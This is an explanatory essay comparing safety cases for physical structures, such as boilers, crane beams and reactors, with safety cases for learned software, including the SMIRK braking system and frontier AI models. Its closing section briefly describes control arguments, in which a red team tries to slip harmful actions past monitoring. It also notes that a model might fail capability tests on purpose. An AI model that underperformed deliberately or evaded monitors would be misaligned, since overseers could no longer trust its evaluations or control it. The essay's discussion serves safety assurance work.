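# Safety cases for learned software compared with the inspection of physical hazards

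## What a safety case is and what kinds of evidence it uses

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear reactors, chemical plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually because a regulator will not let them operate without one. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk. A safety case applies only to the use and setting it describes, so a case for a passenger lift in an office block does not cover the same lift carrying freight in a mine.

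In Britain, where the practice began, an operator must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Wilkinson explains in *Safety Cases* (2002) that "reasonably" makes cost part of the judgement, so the law expects the operator to spend more money on controlling greater risks.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts: the operator's claim, the facts offered as evidence for it, and the argument that links the evidence to the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, gives an example in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors. An operator might claim that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products both in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. The evidence could include engineering calculations, test results and operating experience. ONR notes that an important claim often needs several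 arguments based on different types of evidence.

An invented case for a steam boiler in a laundry shows the parts at work:

- Claim: the boiler is acceptably safe to run at up to 10 bar for the next two years.
- Sub-claim 1: the wall will stay thick enough to hold 10 bar. Evidence: an ultrasonic survey found 11 mm of steel at the thinnest point, the design needs 8 mm, and earlier surveys show a loss of 0.2 mm a year.
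- Sub-claim 2: the pressure cannot rise above 10 bar. Evidence: on a test bench the safety valve opened at 9.5 bar and let steam out faster than the burner can make it.
- Argument: a boiler of this kind bursts only when the pressure exceeds what the wall can hold, and the two sub-claims together rule that out.
- Defeater: last month the laundry switched to untreated water, which may corrode the wall faster than before.

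A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Here, the change to untreated water casts doubt on the step from the past rate of corrosion to the future rate, but not on the measurements. The wall has 3 mm to spare, so corrosion would have to reach 1.5 mm a year to use it up in two years. The owner can show that untreated water never corrodes this steel that fast, go back to treated water, or shorten the claim to six months and then measure again.

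Real claims take much the same form. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), an earlier guide, gives the model claim that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its current condition and to run for a stated number of years. If a known ageing process affects the plant, the case may hold only for a fixed period, after which the operator has to justify the plant afresh, possibly with a new inspection. The same guide tells inspectors to ask whether a case addresses the counter-claims and evidence against it. It also warns that evidence is worthless until someone ties it to a claim. For example, ten years of room temperatures from the boiler house add nothing if no claim depends on them.

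### How the practice began and spread

In 1957 a reactor making plutonium at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The accident led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, the same year as the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. That Act consolidated earlier ones, so nuclear licensing is a little older. The Act requires an operator to have a licence before running a nuclear plant, and Wilkinson writes that an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions.

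Other industries mostly took up the method after disasters. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident occurred at Seveso in Italy two years later. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write a safety report on what could go wrong at their sites and how they would prevent it. The offshore oil industry took up the method later, after the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, as Thompson and Taylor recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation.

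The alternative to a safety case is a list of prescribed rules. Wilkinson quotes British regulations from 1965 that banned anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance in minutes, and many people credited these rules, together with firm enforcement, with a steep fall in accidents. Such rules suit a machine that thousands of factories use in the same way, but they suit oil platforms less well because each platform is different and whoever writes the rules has to foresee the dangers.

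A safety case moves that work to the operator, who must find the hazards, choose the controls and argue that they are enough. The regulator challenges the argument, checks it against what happens on site, and can forbid the activity if the case is poor. Wilkinson supports this division because only the operator knows the installation in depth and the regulator cannot always be there. Under the British offshore system he describes, it is an offence for the operator to run the plant in any way other than the one set out in the accepted case, so the arrangement is far from self-regulation.

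Writing a safety case can reveal hazards. One offshore operator, while preparing a case for a platform from the 1970s, noticed that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. Wilkinson regards such discoveries as the main benefit of preparing a safety case, ahead of the document itself.

A safety case can also leave serious risks uncontrolled. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, described the aircraft's safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The original manufacturers had written it shortly before the accident, and few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew about it. It left 40% of the risks open or badly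 controlled, including the one that killed the crew. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and thought it arose partly because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend not to ask what might make it unsafe. He still thought safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The complaint about paperwork has lasted. In June 2026 the British nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two of its guides with a single simpler one, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) gives the aim as a return to documents that operators actually use.

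### Wear and design faults

The Nimrod fire resulted from a fuel leak and a design that put pipes at about 400 degrees where leaking fuel could reach them. These aircraft had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and maintaining them became harder as the fleet aged.

A perished fuel seal is an example of wear. Wear develops over time and affects different copies of a part at different times. It often leaves a measurable sign before the part fails, so maintenance crews can look for it and fit a new seal. A spare also helps, since two seals of different ages will probably not fail at the same time. Periodic review is partly meant to catch such decay. ONR expects nuclear operators to reassess their plant and its safety case at least every ten years, and to look for new forms of ageing when they do.

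The hot pipe is a design fault, a mistake present in every copy of a system from the start. A replacement pipe of the same design has the same fault. An identical backup is little help because it fails in the same circumstances as the original. The fault also doesn't grow over time, so yearly measurements show no trend.

Software does not wear out. The chip that holds a program may fail, but an intact copy of the program stays the same. When the program itself misbehaves, the cause is a design fault in the broad sense, which includes wrong instructions, wrong requirements and situations the programmer failed to foresee. Suppose a lift controller has a mistake that shows only when two people press call buttons within the same thousandth of a second. Every lift with that controller has the mistake, but most will run for years without revealing it, and a lift that has run well for nine years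 is as likely to fail from it as a new one. The nuclear industry faced this problem early. Bloomfield and Bishop, in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, credit it with a major influence on how engineers develop and check safety-related computer systems, and trace the work of a European group on industrial computers back to the late 1970s.

### Written and learned software

Programmers write most software line by line. A lift controller, for example, might contain an instruction not to start the motor while the doors are open, and a reviewer can find that line and check whether it covers every case.

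Learned software comes about differently. Its developers write a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and let a procedure called training set those numbers from examples. The smallest possible case has one weight. A program predicts how much steel a boiler wall loses by multiplying the years in service by a weight *w*, which starts at an arbitrary 0.5. The first example is a boiler that lost 2 mm in 10 years. The program predicts 5 mm, which is 3 mm too much. Training then corrects the weight by a fixed rule:

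new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error grows as the weight rises. If the developers measure error as the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value, the error is (10*w* − 2)², and its slope at *w* = 0.5 is 60. With a step size of 0.001, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.44. The next prediction is 4.4 mm, which is still too high, so the weight drops again. After many steps, over many boilers, the weight settles near 0.2.

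A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is made by the same kind of procedure on a vastly larger scale, and has many billions of weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in passages of text. Later stages adjust the weights further to make the answers and actions that the developers want more likely. The result is a very large file of numbers and a fairly short written program that does the arithmetic.

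An engineer can read the single weight in the boiler program as a wall loss of about 0.2 mm a year. Nobody chose the weights of a frontier model one at a time, and the file has no notes on what each one does. A design fault may therefore lie in the choice of training examples, in an error measure that rewarded the wrong thing, or in examples that fit two different rules equally well, and there may be no wrong line of code to find. If every boiler in the training set ran on treated water, the weight of 0.2 would pass every test on similar boilers but fail in the laundry that changed its water supply.

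Copies of a learned program share their faults, just as copies of a hand-written program do. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can answer a question well one day and badly the next. This differs from the random failure of a worn part, although the two are easy to confuse, because the model's weights have not changed and every copy has the same chance of giving the bad answer.

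### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from what a system does when people test or use it, and mechanistic evidence comes from how it produces that behaviour internally. An engineer can gather behavioural evidence about a boiler by filling it with water, raising the pressure well above its working level and watching whether it holds. Measuring the wall and calculating its strength from the known properties of steel provides mechanistic evidence. People can gather both kinds of evidence about a written program by running it and reading its code, and about learned software by testing its responses and studying the numbers inside it as it works.

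A behavioural test covers only the conditions tested, so applying its results to other conditions requires a further argument that they are similar enough. A mechanistic calculation can cover untested conditions, but only if the account of the mechanism is right and leaves out nothing that matters.

Established industries rarely rely on behaviour alone to show that a product is safe. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for AI for relying on the developer's failure to find problems at release. They propose gathering evidence from the first design decisions until the system is retired. It is less certain how much this would help with learned software, because training decisions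 affect behaviour much less predictably than a fan blade's thickness affects its strength.

AI developers became interested in safety cases in 2024, and early papers justified the idea by its long use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues record that the UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and that the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. The appeal is similar to that in the offshore industry, since the developer knows the system best and nobody yet knows enough to write a reliable list of rules.

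Such a case could use several kinds of evidence. Inspection looks for physical signs of known kinds of failure, so it relies on knowledge of the mechanism. Statistical testing runs a system on many inputs that resemble real use to estimate how often it will fail. Formal verification uses the code or the weights to prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input covered. Researchers can also test detection methods by deliberately planting a fault in a model and seeing whether investigators can find it. Operating records and accident reports show how systems behaved in real use. Hardware attestation is a signed report from a machine's hardware stating which software is loaded. It can show that the software in use is the version the other evidence describes, but not that the software is safe.

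## How inspection supports a safety claim about a physical structure

Inspection supports a safety claim best when engineers can predict how fast damage will grow, because they can then inspect often enough to find the damage before the structure fails. Fatigue cracks in metal are the standard example. A load far too small to break a steel part can still crack it if it is repeated enough times. Each further repetition lengthens the crack slightly, until the remaining metal cannot carry the load and the part snaps.

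### How long a crack takes to grow

Engineers predict the growth of such cracks with Paris's law, which Paul Paris and a colleague proposed in the early 1960s:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

- *a* is the length of the crack in metres and *N* is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is how far the crack grows in one cycle.
- Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, in megapascals (MPa).
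- ΔK is the stress intensity range, a measure of how hard each cycle works on the metal at the tip of the crack. It rises with the stress range and with the length of the crack, and its unit is MPa√m.
- *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure by growing cracks in samples of the same metal under similar conditions.

This formula for ΔK is a simple version, without the correction that engineers make for the shape of the part.

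Suppose a steel crane beam has *C* = 10⁻¹¹ and *m* = 3, and every lift puts it through a stress range of 100 MPa. Inspectors can detect a crack once it is 1 mm long, and at 25 mm the beam breaks. At 1 mm, ΔK is 100 × √(π × 0.001), or about 5.6, and the crack grows by less than two millionths of a millimetre per lift. At 25 mm it grows 125 times as fast. Integrating Paris's law between the two lengths gives the number of lifts in between:

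N = 2 / (C × Δσ³ × π^1.5) × (1/√0.001 − 1/√0.025) ≈ 909,000

At 500 lifts a day, that takes about five years.

If inspectors examine the beam every 450,000 lifts, they have at least two chances to find the crack after it becomes detectable and before the beam breaks. If each inspection finds 90% of detectable cracks and the two inspections are independent, both miss the crack 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Standards for military aircraft use a similar rule, with repeat inspections at intervals of no more than half the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical.

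The 1% figure holds only if the two inspections miss cracks independently. If all the missed cracks lie behind a bracket where the probe cannot reach, the second inspection misses them too and the figure stays at 10%. The two chances to find a crack are also unequal. A 1 mm crack that is just too small to find at one inspection is only 2.7 mm long at the next. At the one after that, it is 23 mm long and much easier to see, but the beam is less than three weeks from failure.

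The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required this kind of analysis for new types of aeroplane since 1978, according to its *Airworthiness standards*. Manufacturers work out how cracks would grow and how much strength the damaged structure would keep, then base inspections on the results.

### The premises behind the calculation

Inspection logic is the reasoning that a thing is safe because its known ways of failing leave signs that people can measure before it fails. For the crane beam, it rests on six premises:

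- Engineers know the failure mechanism. Repeated loading cracks steel, and Paris's law describes how fast.
- The mechanism leaves a measurable sign. An ultrasonic probe picks up an echo from the crack long before the beam breaks.
- Damage grows gradually. Five years of growth leave time for two inspections.
- Small changes have small effects, so a safety margin helps. If the real stress range is 10% above the estimate, the crack takes about 683,000 lifts to become critical instead of 909,000. The real figure would have to be about 26% above the estimate before a crack could grow from detectable to critical between two inspections.
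- Parts fail largely independently. A neighbouring beam is unlikely to break on the same day, so it can hold the load.
- The thing inspected stays the same thing. The beam in use next month is the one the inspector examined.

The parts of a metal structure do not always fail independently. In an old aircraft, many small cracks can form in neighbouring places that have carried the same loads, and then join up. In *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), the FAA required manufacturers to show with full-scale fatigue tests that this will not happen within an aircraft's design life. *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), the FAA's later guidance, describes how manufacturers can set the period for which the engineering data behind a maintenance programme remain valid.

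### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

Inspection can also fail when engineers understand the mechanism. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped over. About 17 cm of steel should have held it upright, but cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had corroded through the full thickness of the steel. Only a stainless steel lining about 1 cm thick, which was not designed for the task, still held back the water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had sole responsibility for regulating the plant's nuclear safety, later counted the incident among the most serious nuclear safety events in American history.

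The NRC and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 and decided that inspectors would notice a leak well before the lid lost much steel. In the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, an NRC task force explained why inspectors had not noticed the leak in time. Tests had shown that boric acid solution could remove about 10 cm of steel a year, fast enough to go through the lid in the two years between refuelling shutdowns, but few NRC staff knew of those results.

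There were plenty of signs. Boric acid had piled up on the lid, and staff left some of it there during inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000, attributing it to old leaks from joints higher up. Acid also coated the building's air coolers, which staff cleaned at least 27 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The leak monitors went out of service hundreds of times, partly because rust and acid clogged their filters. The operator responded by moving the monitors' sampling points and installing extra air filters in the building.

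The task force judged the damage preventable. It found that the NRC had relied on the inspection programme without checking whether it worked. In the crane example, that would mean assuming a 90% detection rate and never measuring it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* records that the agency afterwards ordered operators of susceptible reactors to examine the surface of the lid and to use methods that find cracks before they leak.

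### Mechanisms and signs in software

Software satisfies fewer of the six premises than steel does. Programs fail through design faults rather than wear, so *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticises AI researchers who borrow methods from hardware safety. Those methods start from the measured rate at which parts break at random and are poor at finding design mistakes.

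People can still inspect written code, but they look for the mistake itself. Programmers know many common kinds, such as storing a number in a space too small to hold it. To recognise a less obvious mistake, a reviewer must compare the code with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes the usual way of organising this, the V-model. Engineers break the requirements for the whole system into increasingly detailed requirements for its parts, then build, test and assemble the parts, with checks at every stage. In a lift, a reviewer can trace the rule that the car must not move with its doors open to a requirement on the motor controller and then to a line of code, or start from the code and trace it back to the rule.

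A reviewer cannot check the weights of learned software against a design. Suppose a learned program decides from a camera picture whether the lift doorway is clear. The reviewer may find that the 48,213th weight is 0.37, but no design document states what it should be. The reviewer can inspect what people chose, which is the training pictures and the error measure. This might reveal that no picture shows a dog's lead stretched across the doorway, but not what the program learned from the other pictures. Researchers are trying to work that out from the network's internals, and they test their methods on models with planted faults.

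Testers can also try to build a list of failure modes from outside. For written code, they often measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Similar measures for learned software count the internal units that the tests have activated. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither measure is enough when a failure depends on what the whole system does. Tests could run every line and activate every unit without ever showing the camera a dog's lead. The paper recommends grouping failures by the conditions in which they occurred and testing hardest near the limits of safe operation. This gives engineers a substitute for a list of known mechanisms, although it starts from failures that someone has already seen.

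### Gradual damage and small changes

Although a program's design faults do not grow, its surroundings can change gradually. If the lens of the lift camera slowly clouds over, engineers can measure how far the new pictures differ from the training pictures and clean the lens before errors become common. This resembles inspecting for wear, but it detects only the changes someone thought to measure.

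Safety margins are harder to carry over to software. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Dijkstra observed that someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range will trust it with all the nails in between. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, similarly argued that a few tests can give strong evidence about a physical product because physical effects vary continuously, but rarely about software. A single comparison in the code can make a program treat 4,999 and 5,000 completely differently.

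The smallest change to a stored program is to flip one bit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Suppose the lift controller stores its load limit of 600 kg as a 16-bit number. Flipping the last bit makes the limit 601 kg, which hardly matters, but flipping the first makes it 33,368 kg.

Dijkstra (1992) proved in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* that any efficient way of storing numbers has some bits that change the value by a large amount when flipped. If flipping any one bit changed the value by at most 1, no two values stored in 16 bits could be more than 16 apart, because at most 16 flips turn any pattern of 16 bits into any other. The memory could then hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 16, whereas ordinary storage holds 0 to 65,535. *The “Small” Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (2019) concludes that no edit to a program counts as small, except perhaps after a very rigorous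 analysis of its effects.

Many programs behave smoothly over most of their range, and learned programs are smoother than written ones in one respect. Training works by following slopes, so a slight change to one weight usually changes the output slightly. However, slight changes to many inputs can add up. For example, a program might check whether a doorway is clear by scoring a picture of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports that the doorway is clear if the total is above 0. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

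A person would barely notice the difference in the picture, but a blocked doorway that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and counts as clear. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. A tester who tried only random changes would conclude that the program had a large safety margin.

### Shared faults

If each of two crane beams has a 1% chance of breaking in a given year, and the breaks are independent, the chance that both break in the same year is 0.01%. Two copies of a program that fail on the same 1% of inputs fail together 1% of the time, so the second copy adds no protection.

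The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, was lost this way. It carried two units to measure its position and movement, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the program tried to convert a number describing horizontal motion into a format too small to hold it. Both units shut down almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the shutdown to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a unit and using the other is sensible if the first has broken, but on this flight the hardware in both units was working.

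The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Engineers had considered protecting this conversion against an oversized number but thought the number could never grow that large. Nobody tested the units with the flight path of Ariane 5.

Engineers can reduce the danger of shared faults by having separate teams write different programs for the same job. *GURU* (2026) describes this design diversity as the established defence in nuclear control systems. The approach helps less if the teams work from the same mistaken specification.

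Asking a language model the same question twice can catch a chance error, but it helps little if training made the wrong answer likely. Two models from different companies should differ more, though perhaps less than expected if they were trained on much of the same text.

### Updates and test pieces

A beam changes slowly with age, while a stored program stays the same until someone updates it. After an update, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. With hand-written code, an engineer can list the changed lines and look for parts that depend on them, although this becomes difficult when the parts are closely connected.

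Retraining a learned program can change almost every weight at once, and comparing the old and new files does not show which behaviours have changed. Adding pictures of dogs' leads to the training data might correct that fault but make the program worse at noticing walking sticks. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that unexpected behaviour is harder to find and repair in such programs than in traditional software because the behaviour comes from data.

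Engineers who test physical structures can make a similar mistake about what they have tested. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how the maker of the first passenger jet pressurised a prototype cabin to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This made the metal at the corners of the squarish windows more resistant to fatigue. The company later used the same cabin for its fatigue test, and the cabin lasted 16,000 cycles, well beyond the planned life of 10,000.

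The Comets that de Havilland sold had never gone through the overpressure applied to its test cabin. In 1954, one broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights and another near Naples after 900, killing 56 people in all. Investigators found clear evidence of fatigue in the Elba wreckage. They recovered very little from the Naples crash but thought the same explanation fitted. British rules later required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin not already used for strength tests.

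### What software offers that steel does not

De Havilland's mistake is easier to avoid with software, because engineers can check bit by bit whether two files are identical. Two beams from the same mill always differ slightly, so anyone who tests one has to allow for variation in the other. A test result for one exact copy of a program holds for all the others under the same conditions, and engineers can apply a single repair to every copy. They can also run thousands of copies at once, which speeds up testing, though showing that failures are very rare may still take more tests than anyone can run.

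An engineer can restore a failed program and run it until it fails again, but can break a beam only once. After the loss of Ariane 5, investigators reproduced the failure in simulation and read the circumstances of the shutdown from the memory of a recovered navigation unit. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault before launch. Developers can also repeat a language model's runs by fixing the random choices used to generate its text. Exact repetition takes some care with large models because tiny rounding differences between runs can change one word and then everything after it.

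Computers can also keep complete logs. At Davis-Besse, investigators had videotapes of the lid inspections, but the pictures showed too few landmarks to tell where on the lid the camera was pointing. A log can record every input and output of a program, with the exact time and version. For a learned program, it can also include all the internal arithmetic, although researchers can so far interpret only part of it.

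## Methods for building a safety case for learned software

### Controlling how people write software

Because a program does not wear out, the main standards for safety-related software control how people write and check it. DO-178C covers software on civil aircraft, and IEC 61508 covers electronic control systems across industry. Both require more work when the consequences of failure are more serious.

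Under such a standard, engineers trace requirements to code and back, as in the V-model, which exposes any code that serves no requirement. They also trace each requirement to the tests that check it, and reviewers check each step. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also calls for tests in which each condition in a decision changes the result on its own. Suppose a lift may start only with its doors closed and a load of at most 600 kg. Three tests are enough:

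- Doors closed, 500 kg: the lift starts.
- Doors open, 500 kg: it stays still.
- Doors closed, 700 kg: it stays still.

A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

Much of the case for these standards rests on their record, because careful work does not guarantee a correct program. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. When software contributed to an accident, the requirements were wrong. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor before its two fatal crashes.

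### Where the trace breaks

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to show what a complete safety case for a learned component looks like (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). One requirement is that the system must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision.

Programmers wrote the code that applies the four-second threshold. It divides the distance to an object by the closing speed, so an object 60 m away and closing at 16 m/s is 3.75 seconds from collision. A reviewer can find the line that compares this time with four seconds, and a tester can try values on either side.

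The word "pedestrian" in the requirement can be traced only to a network with about 7.5 million weights, which a reviewer cannot check against a design. The engineers also could not have written a fuller requirement first, since they would have little need for a learned program if they could define in code what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the data as encoding the specification. Engineers trace each requirement to properties that the data must have and then test what the network has learned. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues made a table linking their requirements for the network to 19 requirements for the pictures.

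### AMLAS and a pedestrian detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for learned software. The method combines a development process with ready-made patterns for the safety argument. Borg and colleagues followed every stage for SMIRK.

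The first stage sets the scope. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The case covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for no reason, which the team called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it.

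In the second stage, engineers turn these hazards into numerical targets. Paterson and colleagues show how to do this for a stop-sign detector. They first ask how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. If one miss were acceptable and a car passed 200 signs in that distance, the detector could miss 0.5% of signs. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the detector can miss a larger share of frames. SMIRK's main target, 93% correct detections, has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked by experiment that it suited their system.

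The third stage deals with data, which should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team generated 4,928 scenes in which one of eight simulated people walked or ran at various speeds, angles and distances, and 100 more with simple shapes such as cones. They used three of the people for training, two for testing during development and three, including the one child, for a final check.

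In the fourth stage, the team trained the network and tested it on the second group. The network mistook too many cones and spheres for people. The team had planned for this with a filter, a second network trained to compress and rebuild pictures. The filter rebuilds unfamiliar things badly, so SMIRK ignores any object whose rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.

For the fifth stage, engineers who had taken no part in the network's development tested it on the last group of people and shapes:

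| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With the filter, SMIRK met every limit. Within 80 m, the filter cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how the two hazards compare, which the table doesn't show. The misses also came in clusters. SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians in single images, so if misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image runs would contain two or more misses. The actual share was about six times that.

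In the last stage, the team tested the network in the complete braking system. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a person 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. The network had met its requirement, which was only to brake, but the braking came too late to prevent the collision.

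AMLAS makes weak points like these visible. It does not supply the missing link between the requirement and the weights, because the evidence that the network learned the right thing is still a set of test results. The test pictures came from the same simulator as the training pictures. Borg and colleagues warn that their scenes contain only what they put there, so the network was exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. They forbid anyone to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

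Car makers now have similar guidance. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies a specification for AI in road vehicles to a learned object detector.

### From one component to a general-purpose model

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks that do one task, such as classifying pictures, rather than for large language models. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to both kinds of model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They want a case to weigh safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical and social parts of the argument, and build on established safety practice.

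One method divides the case into four linked arguments, covering the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, any model trained for one purpose, and any general-purpose model. One example is a program that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors know that a drug for raising blood pressure could harm a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers can penalise the model during training for recommending the drug in such cases. The safety case should let a reviewer trace the doctors' concern to the penalty, and then to evidence that the penalty worked.

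For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes mostly from capability tests, outside audits and red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The BIG argument shows where this evidence belongs in a larger case, but does not make it stronger.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases. The team, mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types. They also wrote patterns for four recurring difficulties: developers discover a model's abilities only after training, there is no agreed right answer to test against, the model keeps changing, and decisions depend on thresholds.

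Lee and colleagues try the approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Experts may disagree about which bid is best, so a developer cannot just count wrong answers. The developer could instead argue that the system does no worse than the officials who previously did the work. They point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines never received formal certification. Such a comparison can show that a new system adds little risk, but not that the old level of risk was acceptable.

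### Looking for reasons to doubt

A template helps people complete an argument whether or not the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in this work. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires safety case writers to search for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, at every step. Each defeater gets its own argument and evidence, and the writers must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They keep refuted defeaters on file because a reviewer may well have the same doubt.

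The method also separates what a test measured from what people conclude from it. For SMIRK, the measured claim is that the system detected pedestrians correctly in 94.4% of certain simulated images. The useful claim would be that it detects pedestrians on the kind of road in its scope. Inferring the second claim from the first requires a theory, meaning an accepted account of why this kind of test supports this kind of conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI evaluation lacks such theories, and that red teaming and random testing therefore give very low confidence.

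To weigh a piece of evidence, they suggest measures such as:

weight = log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

Here P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing evidence *E* if claim *C* is true, and P(*E* | not *C*) is the probability of seeing it if *C* is false. Suppose the claim is that a detector has no serious blind spot, and a week of testing finds none. If the claim is true, that result is certain. If testers would miss a real blind spot 90% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and someone who began 50% confident should now be 53% confident. If testers would miss it 5% of the time, the ratio is 20 and confidence should rise to 95%. The test report could be identical in both cases, so a safety case needs evidence about how good the testers are at finding blind spots.

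Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend relying less on the model. A guard, a simpler program that engineers can check thoroughly, can block dangerous outputs whatever the model does. Guards work well for limits that are easy to state, such as a maximum temperature in a chemical plant, but a simple guard against bad advice is much harder to write.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Much of the work on safety cases for frontier models builds on a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. The paper describes four types of argument and focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as events causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

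An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Developers support it by giving the model dangerous tasks and showing that it fails. The argument is weaker if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability or the model failed on purpose, and it no longer holds once a new model succeeds. A control argument is that monitoring and restricted access would stop the model even if it were both capable and hostile. To test this, one team tries to get harmful actions past the safeguards that another team has set up. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that has already earned trust.

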